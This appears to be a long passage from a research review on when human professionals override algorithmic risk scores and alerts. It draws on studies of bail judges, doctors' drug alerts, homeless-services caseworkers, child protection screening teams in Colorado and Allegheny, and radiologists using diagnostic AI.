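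The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They responded similarly to the facts the algorithm uses, but differently to some of the other facts in the report. The table shows how each fact changed the chance of release, in percentage points, for otherwise similar defendants with the same score.

| | Better judges | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Used by the algorithm** | | |
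| On probation or parole | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Drug charge | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| **Not used by the algorithm** | | |
| Out-of-state address | −3.3 | −9.1 |
| No telephone number | −6.4 | −9.6 |
| Violent charge involving an adult | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Officer noted an aggravating factor | −0.5 | +2.3 |

According to Angelova and colleagues, an out-of-state address or a missing phone number barely predicts misconduct, while a violent charge or an aggravating factor does predict it. The weaker judges therefore gave too much weight to addresses and phone numbers and too little to violent charges and aggravating factors.

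The researchers then modeled each group of judges, much as Goldberg had modeled his clinicians. Each model imitated the group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so departing from their usual pattern improved their decisions.

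It is not clear what distinguished the better judges from the weaker ones. A model that imitates the judges using only the algorithm's inputs accounts for about 0.7 of the weaker judges' 3.5 excess points, and adding the report's other facts raises this only to about 1.0. Neither version explains much of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage. Since judges usually decided from the report, one would expect the better judges' knowledge to come from it. They may have combined the facts in ways that the model missed, or used details that the researchers hadn't coded. Luck may also have contributed, because the researchers sorted the judges by the same outcomes that they then tried to explain.

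Alternatively, the better judges may have prevented misconduct instead of predicting it. They were 9 points more likely to make drug or alcohol treatment a condition of release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, whereas the weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. The method treats each defendant's potential for misconduct as fixed, but if treatment or supervision reduces it, a judge could beat the algorithm without being any better at predicting misconduct.

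Some of the weaker judges' disagreement came from events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while already on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the case is little help in predicting how the next defendant will behave. Over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.064). Across all the judges, the release rate fell by about 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released didn't measurably fall.

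The researchers also asked judges what they considered when deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 of them rated 19 factors from 1 to 5. The better judges and the others said they gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm uses. The better judges were 16 points more likely to give above-median weight to personal circumstances such as mental health, drug use and money, and 19 points less likely to give it to race and sex. With so few judges, both differences are borderline statistically significant, and people don't always know what sways them. But the answers are consistent with the better judges' greater use of treatment conditions and their smaller racial gap in release rates among defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

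### Doctors who depart from predicted risk

Medicine has a milder form of the selective labels problem. A doctor who sends a patient home without a heart test gets no test result, but the patient may still come back with a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used such later outcomes in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They trained a model to predict a patient's risk of heart attack, then looked at cases where doctors' testing decisions departed from that risk.

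Doctors' tests of low-risk patients were generally not worthwhile, though they often should have been if the doctors had noticed something the model missed. Some of the high-risk patients left untested went on to suffer serious harm or die, which suggests that doctors didn't always have good reasons for not testing them. The amount of testing also varied from shift to shift, and this natural experiment supported both findings. Doctors were therefore testing some patients needlessly while missing others. Financial incentives to test more can't easily explain both mistakes. The researchers suggest that doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain.

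The doctors may still have known something extra. The emergency doctors who passed the pair-swap test also made fewer correct decisions than simple cutoffs produced.

Research on treatment guidelines is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies. In 2021, Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were not justified by measurable differences in how much patients would benefit. In 2022, Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medicines. The doctors may have known when a guideline didn't suit them, but people can also be unwise about their own health.

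### Drug alerts

Doctors override the pop-up warnings in prescribing software more often than they override most other decision aids. The software checks each order against rules about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and the doctor can cancel the order or dismiss the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46% to 96%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors later reviewed patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate.

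| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

(These ranges come from the results that Poly and colleagues list for each study. The limits in their summary differ slightly.)

Doctors override allergy alerts and drug interaction alerts at similar rates, but reviewers nearly always approve of the allergy overrides and often disapprove of the interaction overrides. Override rates alone would give a hospital no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently. Reviewers' standards also seem to vary. In two studies of intensive care units in 2016, reviewers judged 0% and 82% of interaction overrides appropriate, and it is hard to believe that the doctors differed that much.

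An override counts as "appropriate" here if the doctor's reason was acceptable under guidelines, whether or not the patient was harmed. Only five of the 23 studies looked for harm from the drugs, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

Many of these overrides don't involve any disagreement about the facts. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, reviewers rated most of one system's alerts as correct in content, but many were irrelevant to the patient. A doctor can be right to dismiss such an alert even when its content is correct. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts between 2020 and 2024, and 845 of those overrides concerned patients who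 had taken such a painkiller before. Doctors overrode only 4% of the alerts for patients who had not taken one. Prior use is useful information, but it was already in the records, so the software could have used it too.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient (33%) or adjust the dose (27%), so whether these overrides were sensible depends on what the doctors did afterwards.

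*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of interaction alerts in primary care, checked what prescribers did after overriding an alert and compared them by seniority. Reviewers judged 58% of staff physicians' overrides appropriate, compared with 79% of other prescribers', but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10). Among the appropriate overrides, staff physicians did what they had said they would do in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 147 of 195 (75%) for the others, a highly significant difference. The staff physicians may have decided that monitoring was unnecessary, or they may have picked whichever reason dismissed the alert fastest.

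In a hospital emergency department, by contrast, senior doctors overrode alerts less often. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* gives rates of 64% for residents, 61% for fellows and 56% for faculty, and the gap remained after adjustment for other factors. Nobody judged whether those overrides were appropriate. Residents also received 90% of the 102,887 alerts, so they may have been more tired of them. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* fits that explanation because, over 18 months, override rates rose more among trainees and fellows than among faculty, and more among doctors who received more alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors miss the alerts that matter.

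How often doctors override alerts also depends on how the software presents them. At the hospital in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital reserves stronger alerts for more serious problems, which may explain part of the difference, but doctors' knowledge of their patients is very unlikely to explain a drop from 97% to 1%.

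### Overrides that follow free places

Staff may also disagree with a recommendation but follow it because overriding would use up something scarce. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who places homeless households. The default is to give a scarce place to the neediest household, but sometimes another household would benefit more. The caseworker can make only a limited number of overrides, so she should use one only if:

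gain from overriding now ≥ expected value of keeping the override for later

Suppose a decision-maker has one override left and two days to use it. Overriding gains nothing on half of all days, and on the rest it is equally likely to gain 2 or 10. Keeping the override until tomorrow is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 on average. If today's gain is 2, she should follow the default even though she knows it is wrong, and an analyst would record that she agreed with it.

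Pokharel and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of distributions, how often an ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. Multiplying all the gains by 100 would not change this rate, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor. If a few cases offer enormous gains, she should save her overrides for them, but she has less reason to wait when the gains are all similar.

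The researchers compared the model with St Louis records from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which is scarcer and offers more support. The caseworkers had no algorithm. The researchers later fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted any departure from it as an override. These "overrides" are therefore departures from the caseworkers' own usual practice.

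When more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction. An increase of 4.4 departures, a typical variation, was associated with 19% lower odds. More departures from shelters had the opposite effect. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower at weekends. Overrides were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in November, December or June.

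The link between overrides and free places comes partly from how overrides were defined. The tree used only facts about the household, so if transitional housing was full and a household went to a shelter instead, that counted as an override whatever the caseworker thought. An analyst who matched households on their characteristics could therefore mistake the effect of a free bed for a caseworker's insight. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that the Monday pattern has other possible explanations too, since difficult cases may wait over the weekend for more staff. They did not compare caseworkers by experience.

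Overrides can also have bad consequences for the decision-maker. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. She suggests that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

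### Goals outside the measured outcome

Bail suits an outcome study because the law gives judges one narrow aim. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges could consider a fact about a defendant only if it was relevant to the risk of misconduct. Some judges might still care more about violence than about missed court dates, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct. The algorithm outperformed 76% of judges at preventing missed court dates, 89% at preventing new arrests and 94% at preventing new arrests for violence. Differences in how judges prioritize these outcomes therefore don't explain the main result.

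Judges may have had aims that the law didn't allow. Results were similar when the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, but they did not report the same check for defendants with jobs or young children. If a judge released a mother of three instead of a single man with a slightly lower risk, the method would record a loss of accuracy, even if the judge had ranked their risks correctly and broken the rules out of sympathy. The comparison also holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it can't show how many people a judge ought to release. That depends on how one weighs a missed court date or a new crime against weeks in jail for someone who hasn't been convicted.

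Judges may legitimately pursue several aims at once when sentencing. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia, which introduced risk scores for people convicted of felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The public safety gains the tool's designers had expected did not appear.

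Leniency towards a high-risk 19-year-old counts as a mistake when judges are assessed on how well they predict crime. But a judge who thinks young people deserve a second chance may accept the prediction and still shorten the sentence. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that accuracy may not be a court's only or most important goal, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing which outcome to predict is itself a value judgement.

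But other goals can't excuse every override. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* also reports that judges who had a risk assessment still considered defendants' race and gender as well as their age. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, mentions evidence that Black defendants received longer sentences, which may reflect bias in how judges depart from recommendations. Records of reoffending can show how many further crimes followed from leniency towards the young, or whether harsher treatment of Black defendants prevented any, but they can't establish that a defendant's youth is a legitimate reason to override a score and race is not.

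## Child protection and hospital staff observed at work

Court records show what a judge decided after seeing a score, but not what she would have decided without it or how she reached her decision. Child protection researchers have studied both. Some have shown staff a risk score for randomly chosen cases and compared the results with those from the other cases. Others have recorded staff discussing families, or sat beside them while they worked.

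### Trials of a risk score

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, report a trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022. In most cases, the hotline worker only writes down the allegation. The next weekday morning, a team of about five social workers looks up the family's history, discusses the referral and decides whether to send an investigator, which it does about 30% of the time. In the trial, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years, but only for randomly chosen families. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children, and about 170 workers sat on the teams.

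The model relied mostly on the family's earlier dealings with child protection and used nothing from the current allegation. Workers had the allegation and could look up nearly all of the model's inputs, so they had more information than the model in every case. They were free to ignore the score, but they wrote it in their notes at least 73% of the time when it was available.

The researchers used hospital records from the whole state to build an index of harm to the children. It combined six kinds of visit that can point to abuse or neglect, such as injuries, exposure to drugs or alcohol, and emergencies that better care might have prevented. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see a score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children (p = 0.068). In a January 2025 draft, Grimon and Mills had reported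 a 29% fall in injuries.

This evidence is encouraging but not strong. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the reductions was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. When they instead counted each visit once, the reduction was 13%, with a p-value of 0.10. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, a difference of roughly 20 children. This is the most striking result, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance either. One check does support the score having an effect. For 11% of the children who should have had a score, it was temporarily unavailable when workers tried to look it up. Those children fared no better than the ones assigned to have no score, as one would expect if the score itself made the difference.

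Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, tested a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. They randomised teams instead of families, so on a given day only some teams had access to the score. According to Grimon and Mills, who describe an earlier version of the study, teams with the score spent slightly less time on their discussions and changed their investigation rates somewhat, but the trial was too small to detect effects on children. Eiermann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the trial, add that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to drop low-risk ones.

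A third trial took place in Northampton County, where supervisors received the score with the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports results for 4,752 referrals over 14 months. The score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The placements themselves could explain some of that fall, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home where maltreatment might occur or be reported.

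| Trial | Decisions when staff had the score | What happened to children |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | As many investigations as before, but of different children | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases | Too little data to tell |
| Baron and colleagues | More placements and services for the highest-risk children | Fewer later maltreatment reports |

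### Better decisions that didn't follow the score

In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate when they could not see the score, and seeing it barely changed this. State law may partly explain the result, because it requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history and rules it out for others. Many high-scoring children had also had a recent visit (30% of those with the highest score had one in the year before the referral), so another visit might have added little.

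Teams that saw a score chose different children to investigate. Among the children not investigated, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team had seen a score (p ≈ 0.07). No investigator visited these children after the first referral, so the teams had most likely become better at recognising who was safe to leave alone. Among the children who were investigated, investigators found an injury on 11% when the team had seen a score and 6% when it had not. Investigators did not normally see the score themselves.

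The admissions experiment showed that decisions can track a score closely even when the score has little influence on them. This trial suggests that a tool can also influence decisions that don't track its score closely. A manager who judged the tool by how closely staff followed it would have concluded that it had no effect.

However, better targeting can explain the whole benefit only if investigations prevent a lot of harm. The teams left about 70% of the children uninvestigated, so the 0.06 difference in harm among those children accounts for 0.042 of the overall reduction of 0.05. But choosing safer children to leave alone only moves riskier ones into the investigated group. By the same arithmetic, the investigated children should have come to about 0.14 standard deviations more harm than investigated children in the other trial group. They came to about 0.03 less, so their investigations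 would have had to prevent about 0.17 standard deviations more harm per child. For comparison, children whom the agency placed in foster care during the trial differed from the rest by 0.46 standard deviations.

Separate evidence also suggests that investigations protect children. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025) compared children just above and just below a threshold above which an investigation is the default. Those just above it had fewer injuries in the two months after the referral. This makes Grimon and Mills's account plausible, but an effect as large as 0.17 still seems high, and chance may have exaggerated the overall reduction.

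The trial also provides some of the best evidence on overrides in child protection. Dropping a referral with a score of 20 is about the clearest way a team can disagree with the tool. When teams couldn't see the score, the children they dropped who would have scored 20 later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. When teams could see it, the figure was about 0.1. Teams that saw the score did not investigate noticeably more of the high-scoring children, so they weren't simply deferring to the tool. If the difference in harm is real (p = 0.070), seeing the score helped teams judge when to disagree with it.

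The teams' notes provide some evidence of how the score helped. When it was available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long history, which left the team free to ask what had changed in the family since. These are small shifts in vocabulary, and notes record only part of a conversation. But the benefits were also concentrated in the referrals where such help should matter most: those with notes that expressed uncertainty, those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss, and those involving a child with a recent hospital visit. There was more harm to prevent among children in these groups, which may explain part of the pattern.

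The researchers also simulated a tool that decided alone, by investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the tool, such as that no child would have been harmed by not getting an investigation that staff had ordered. If investigations have effects of a realistic size, teams with the score still did slightly better than the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tool would also have investigated many more Hispanic and low-income children. The paper reports a fall in investigations of low-scoring Black children, but the trial included only 170 Black children, too few for firm conclusions about this fall.

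### Why the results differ

Grimon and Mills think the Douglas County trial found less because of disruption from COVID-19 and the way it was randomised. Most reported families had been reported before, and in Douglas County a team might have the score for one report of a family but not for the next. If half of all teams have the score and a family first discussed without it is reported twice more, there is a 75% chance that at least one later team will see it. After a year or two, teams have seen the scores of many families in the comparison group, which shrinks any difference in harm between the groups. The effect on a single decision is easier to measure because it doesn't depend on what later teams saw.

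The two trials may therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both counties, the score had little or no effect on how often teams investigated families at a given level of risk. Grimon and Mills base their larger claims on hospital records and on a comparison of the children whose families were not investigated.

The procedures also differed in a way that could matter. Teams in Douglas County were supposed to open the score only after they had discussed the referral and reached a view. In the other county, a team member looked it up once someone had read the allegation aloud, and the team then deliberated. Teams that see the score first can use it to direct their discussion towards a sibling or a recent change at home, whereas teams that have already reached a view can only use it to confirm or challenge their decision. Staff in Douglas County also knew less about the tool. Grimon and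 Mills report that their workers knew its inputs and what it predicted, whereas some in Douglas County admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. In the demand-forecasting experiments, people were better at choosing when to depart from an algorithm's forecasts once they knew which facts it used. No child protection trial has yet varied the order or the training, so both explanations are guesses.

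Supervisors in Northampton County instead decided which cases needed closer scrutiny and, in time, services or a foster placement. Those decisions are closer to what such scores predict than deciding whether one phone call warrants a visit, which may be why the supervisors' decisions moved towards the score.

### What teams said when they disagreed

To study how teams bring a score into their discussions, Eiermann and colleagues transcribed videos of team meetings in Douglas County, recorded soon after the tool was introduced. Of the 52 recordings, 41 were usable, and these covered 207 referrals, some of which went to teams with access to the score. The teams spent about 12 minutes on each referral: three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report, and most of the rest on discussion.

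The team formed a view before looking at the score, so the transcripts show what the score changed, much as a first diagnosis does in an experiment with doctors. The researchers found only two decisions that a score changed, both toward more scrutiny. In one, the team had decided to drop an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing a score of 16, a member asked the others to reconsider, since nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had dropped an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uneasy, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case.

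The rate of two changes in 207 referrals understates how often scores changed minds, because many of the teams had no score to look at. The researchers also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), but with so few referrals their estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval includes both a rough tripling of the odds of an investigation between a score of 1 and a score of 20 and a fall of about 85%. The conversations are stronger evidence that scores seldom changed decisions.

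When a score differed from the team's view, members usually explained why the tool had got it wrong. They gave three kinds of reason.

Some said the tool put too much weight on the past. One team dropped a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the parents' drug or alcohol problems were old, and the agency had already looked into them. The objection has some basis, because the tool took no account of the current report, so a sudden crisis in a family with no record could not raise its score. But a family's past does help to predict its future, and knowing that a problem is old isn't enough to decide how much weight it deserves.

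Others thought a single risk factor had inflated the score. In one referral, someone had reported the parents' drinking but also mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks. The team attributed the high score to alcohol. They couldn't check this because the screen didn't show what had contributed to the score, and the training hadn't covered how the model weighed its 460 inputs.

The third complaint was that the tool lacked context. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected earlier allegations against a parent with whom the child didn't stay overnight. The relevant adult was a new step-parent who was temporarily living with the child. Teams also justified four decisions not to investigate by noting that the family was already in contact with social workers or that the parents had been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. Reasons like these come closest to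 contextual knowledge because they name a particular fact that another person could check.

Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that agreed with its decision. Teams said that such a score made sense and moved on to the next referral. Yet a low score for a family with no history should have aroused as much suspicion as a high score for a family with a long one, since both depend on the past. Teams also raised their objections after they had reached a view, so the objections were reasons for not changing that view rather than the original reasons for it, and at least some may be rationalisations. One worker who was surprised by a score said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think."

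Some workers explained the tool's scores incorrectly. One attributed a low score to the family's history containing only a drink-driving charge, but the model had no data on parents' criminal records. The team may still have been right that the family was in trouble, because the report described a recent divorce that might have led to heavy drinking. How well workers explain a score doesn't show whether their decision was right. To find out whether the context that teams cite helps predict what happens to children, researchers would have to link the transcripts to later outcomes and apply something like the pair-swap test.

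None of this shows whether experienced workers disagree with the tool differently from new ones. The researchers told speakers apart by clothes and similar clues, so they could follow a person within a meeting but not across meetings. They couldn't tell how long the person who spotted the step-parent had been in the job. Grimon and Mills had no information about individual workers' characteristics either. In both counties teams made the decisions, so one experienced member could have supplied the knowledge behind a whole team's disagreement.

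The evidence is better for the investigators who visit families. An abstract on the American Economic Association's website describes a study in an agency that assigned investigators to cases at random, so the experienced ones were not given the harder families. If a child stayed at home, an investigator whose skill was one standard deviation above average reduced the child's chance of future maltreatment by about 20%. Skill rose quickly over the first few years in the job and then levelled off. Screeners may not improve in the same way, because they hear about a child for 12 minutes, while investigators can learn more from meeting the family and seeing the home.

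### What Allegheny's workers know, and how they study the tool

In Allegheny County, Kawakami and colleagues could ask workers about their disagreements as they happened. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The workers thought aloud as they worked, except during calls.

The screeners treated the records as evidence about a family's story. One screener found that a parent had a criminal history but had stayed out of trouble for the past decade. The screener saw other signs that the parent had made a fresh start, and decided that the old offences were irrelevant to the child's safety. Screeners also considered who was calling and why, including whether a caller from another culture had misunderstood what he saw. A supervisor gave truancy as an example of a case where the score is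 obviously misleading. A 15-year-old may get a high score because of the family's dealings with other public services, even though the only complaint is that he has been skipping school.

These judgements use information that the model lacks or has only in crude form. Since 2018 the tool has taken account of the type of allegation, but only in broad categories such as neglect or conflict between parent and child, which don't convey how frightened a caller sounded. Such details could have helped screeners make the corrective overrides found in the county's records. But Kawakami and colleagues did not track what happened to the children, so their examples show what workers consider, not how often it leads them to the right answer.

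A worker who knows more about a family also needs to know what the score already includes. Allegheny deliberately told its staff little about this, because the tool's designers and administrators worried that workers who understood it might change what they entered to get the score they wanted. Most of the staff had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked, and one screener asked the researchers to explain it to her.

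The staff made up for this by investigating for themselves. After researching a family, screeners sometimes bet on the score before running the tool. They sat close together and discussed surprising results, although the official procedure assigns each case to one screener and one supervisor. Some compared the scores with and without a particular relative, which is a sensible way to find out whether a father who never sees the child is responsible for a high score.

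They learned this way that repeated referrals raise the score and that younger children get higher scores than teenagers. They had also noticed that adding people to a report tends to raise the score. This is true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowers the score slightly. A screener who discounts a high score because the family has many children is therefore correcting for an error the tool doesn't make, and may judge the risk less accurately as a result. One supervisor attributed high scores partly to families' use of public benefits, though the county had removed welfare records from the model in November 2018. A screener told the researchers that the allegations had no effect on the score, then re-ran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise.

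Workers learn something about the tool by using it, but slowly and unreliably. The score combines many inputs, and a screener who guesses that one of them is responsible for a score seldom finds out whether she is right. A supervisor saw a score change from 14 to 7 between runs with no apparent change in the inputs, and some workers concluded that the tool was too erratic to trust. Several said they would pay more attention to it if they knew which factors had contributed most to a score.

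Of the nine screeners, four had been in the job for at least five years, four for less than three, and one for somewhere in between. All four supervisors had at least five years in their posts. The researchers combined these details to protect people's identities and did not compare veterans' reasoning with newcomers', so the interviews can't explain why juniors followed the score a little more closely than seniors in Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis.

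### Different goals, and pressure to agree

Some of the disagreement in Allegheny would remain even if everyone understood the tool perfectly, because workers care most about whether the child is safe now. Managers had tended to blame this focus on a lack of trust. In 2018 a deputy director said that getting screeners to believe in the score was a process. But Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers objected to basing decisions on long-term risk at all, because they didn't think it was their job. Others liked a long-term forecast alongside their own view of the immediate danger, but were confused about how to combine the two.

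One kind of screener will override the tool in the same way no matter how accurate it becomes. Another kind might use it better if the county told them how much weight to give a forecast when nothing in the call suggests an emergency. An analyst who sees only their overrides can't tell the two kinds apart, and more training on how the model works would help only the second.

Some staff also said they had followed the score against their own judgement and sent investigators to families. Staff knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they had overridden the mandatory investigations. Nobody had told them how many overrides were too many, but they sensed that they had gone over the limit in some months. Following the score against their judgement put supervisors in an awkward position, because the caseworkers who made the visits complained about pointless ones and had never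 seen the score that prompted them.

Workload had the opposite effect. The researchers watched a supervisor drop a referral with a score of 13, partly to avoid overloading caseworkers. One screener estimated that the county would need at least 50% more caseworkers if it always followed the tool. Researchers who observed meetings at a child welfare agency for two years found that policies and scarce resources, combined with such tools, can make the decision-making process less fair, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

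Staff had to write an explanation to override a mandatory investigation. The designers hoped this would encourage reflection and give them feedback about the tool's mistakes. Staff found it tedious, and when they received a reply, it often explained why the score had been right. Some stopped giving feedback. Workers also told Kawakami and colleagues that they thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, because they had got used to it and no longer expected their objections to improve it.

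In Allegheny, all screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely over time. Such a trend in override rates may reflect growing trust in the tool, and the repair of the software fault gave staff some reason to trust it. But according to the workers, part of the change may be resignation. If so, experience with the tool made them less likely to speak up but no less likely to notice a mistake.

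### Radiologists and physicians

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate bone age. In all three departments, the AI's results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement. Because the tools gave no reasons for their results, radiologists became less certain.

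Radiologists in only one of the three departments consistently took the AI's results into account in their final judgements. They did so by questioning each result and working out how it related to what they had seen themselves, which the researchers call "AI interrogation". Radiologists in the other two departments didn't do this, and they didn't use the AI's results in their final decisions.

All three groups were trained specialists, so professional expertise alone doesn't lead people to examine an AI's advice. Whether they examine it also affects what can be learned from an override. A radiologist who disagrees after rechecking the image for whatever the AI might have detected has taken a second look at the evidence, while the override of one who routinely sets the AI aside reflects only her first reading. The Allegheny screeners who re-ran a score without one relative were checking their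 tool in much the same way, with less information. Such checks take time, and radiologists may have none left for them if their department expects them to read more scans because they have AI.

In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to diagnose patients with the help of an AI that gave both correct and incorrect advice. From interviews, questionnaires and recordings of physicians thinking aloud, they identified five patterns of decision-making. The successful patterns were those in which physicians monitored both their own thinking and the system. A physician who didn't might settle a disagreement using a general belief, such as how good these systems are, without returning to the patient's data, or might look for further evidence but stop too soon.

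The study included only 12 experienced physicians, so it is better at describing these mistakes than at showing who makes them. It does suggest why a long career might help less than one would hope. When an AI contradicts a physician, she has to judge how reliable her own diagnosis is and how reliable the AI is for a patient like this one. Years of practice can help with the first judgment, provided she has learned what happened to her patients. The second requires experience of the AI's mistakes, and a consultant has no more of that than a resident when a hospital installs a new system.

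## What happens to novices who learn the work with the aid

A consultant who is new to an AI aid already knows how to do the work without it, but people who join the hospital later learn the job with it. They will eventually replace all their seniors in the department, so it matters whether they can tell when the aid is wrong.

### Years in the job and years without the aid

The Allegheny juniors tracked the score slightly more closely than the seniors did. This may be because they had spent less time in the job, or because, unlike the seniors, they had never screened calls for the county without a score. If time in the job explains the difference, today's juniors will come to resemble the seniors. If experience of working without a score explains it, they won't, and the seniors' way of working will disappear when the last of them retires.

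Records from one office can't easily separate the two. Suppose the office introduced its tool in 2016 and each screener handles 300 cases a year.

| | Cases without the tool | Cases with the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior in 2019 | 1,500 | 900 | 2,400 |
| Junior in 2019 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| The same junior in 2024 | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

In 2019 the two screeners have used the tool equally often, but the senior has handled many more cases overall. By 2024 the junior has handled as many cases as the senior had in 2019, but she has used the tool on far more of them. Because the total is the sum of cases handled with the tool and cases handled without it, no comparison can change just one of the three. A researcher can still ask whether a case handled without the tool teaches a screener more than a case handled with it.

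Cheng and Chouldechova propose counting experience with the tool separately from experience in the job, which would help to answer that. They want to test the hypothesis that people use a tool more as they get used to it and less as they become more expert in the job. But in a single office, the cases handled without the tool are all older, and policies and supervisors may have been different then.

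A better comparison would follow two groups of beginners through the same number of cases, say their first 500. Only one group would see the score. Both would then judge the same test cases, some with no score and some with a wrong one. Ideally the agency would assign beginners to the groups at random. Otherwise, researchers could compare counties that introduced the same tool in different years. They would also have to track the people who left, since those who last for 500 cases in a high-turnover job may not be typical.

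### Structured tools in social work

Social work researchers worried about novices well before agencies had predictive models. Many child protection agencies use structured decision tools, forms that turn a worker's answers to fixed questions into a risk level or a recommended response. Philip Gillingham and Cathy Humphreys reported in 2010 that workers using these tools in Queensland, Australia, often made their decision first and completed the form afterwards. The following year, Gillingham argued that such tools could keep novices from developing expertise, because novices might learn to complete forms instead of learning to assess families.

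If experienced workers decide before they use the form, it isn't replacing their judgment. The risk that it will is greater for a newcomer who has no view of her own when she starts on the form. But observing an office where everyone uses the forms can't show how its newcomers would have developed without them.

The usual argument for giving beginners an aid is that they need structure because they don't yet know what to ask. The neonatal nurses' cues for infection partly support this, since new nurses could learn the cues once researchers had written them down. Unlike a score, though, a list of cues leaves the judgement to the nurse. A trainee who must record her own rating before she opens the score still gets practice, and she can immediately compare her rating with the model's. But unless someone also tells her what happened to the family, she learns only how to agree with the model.

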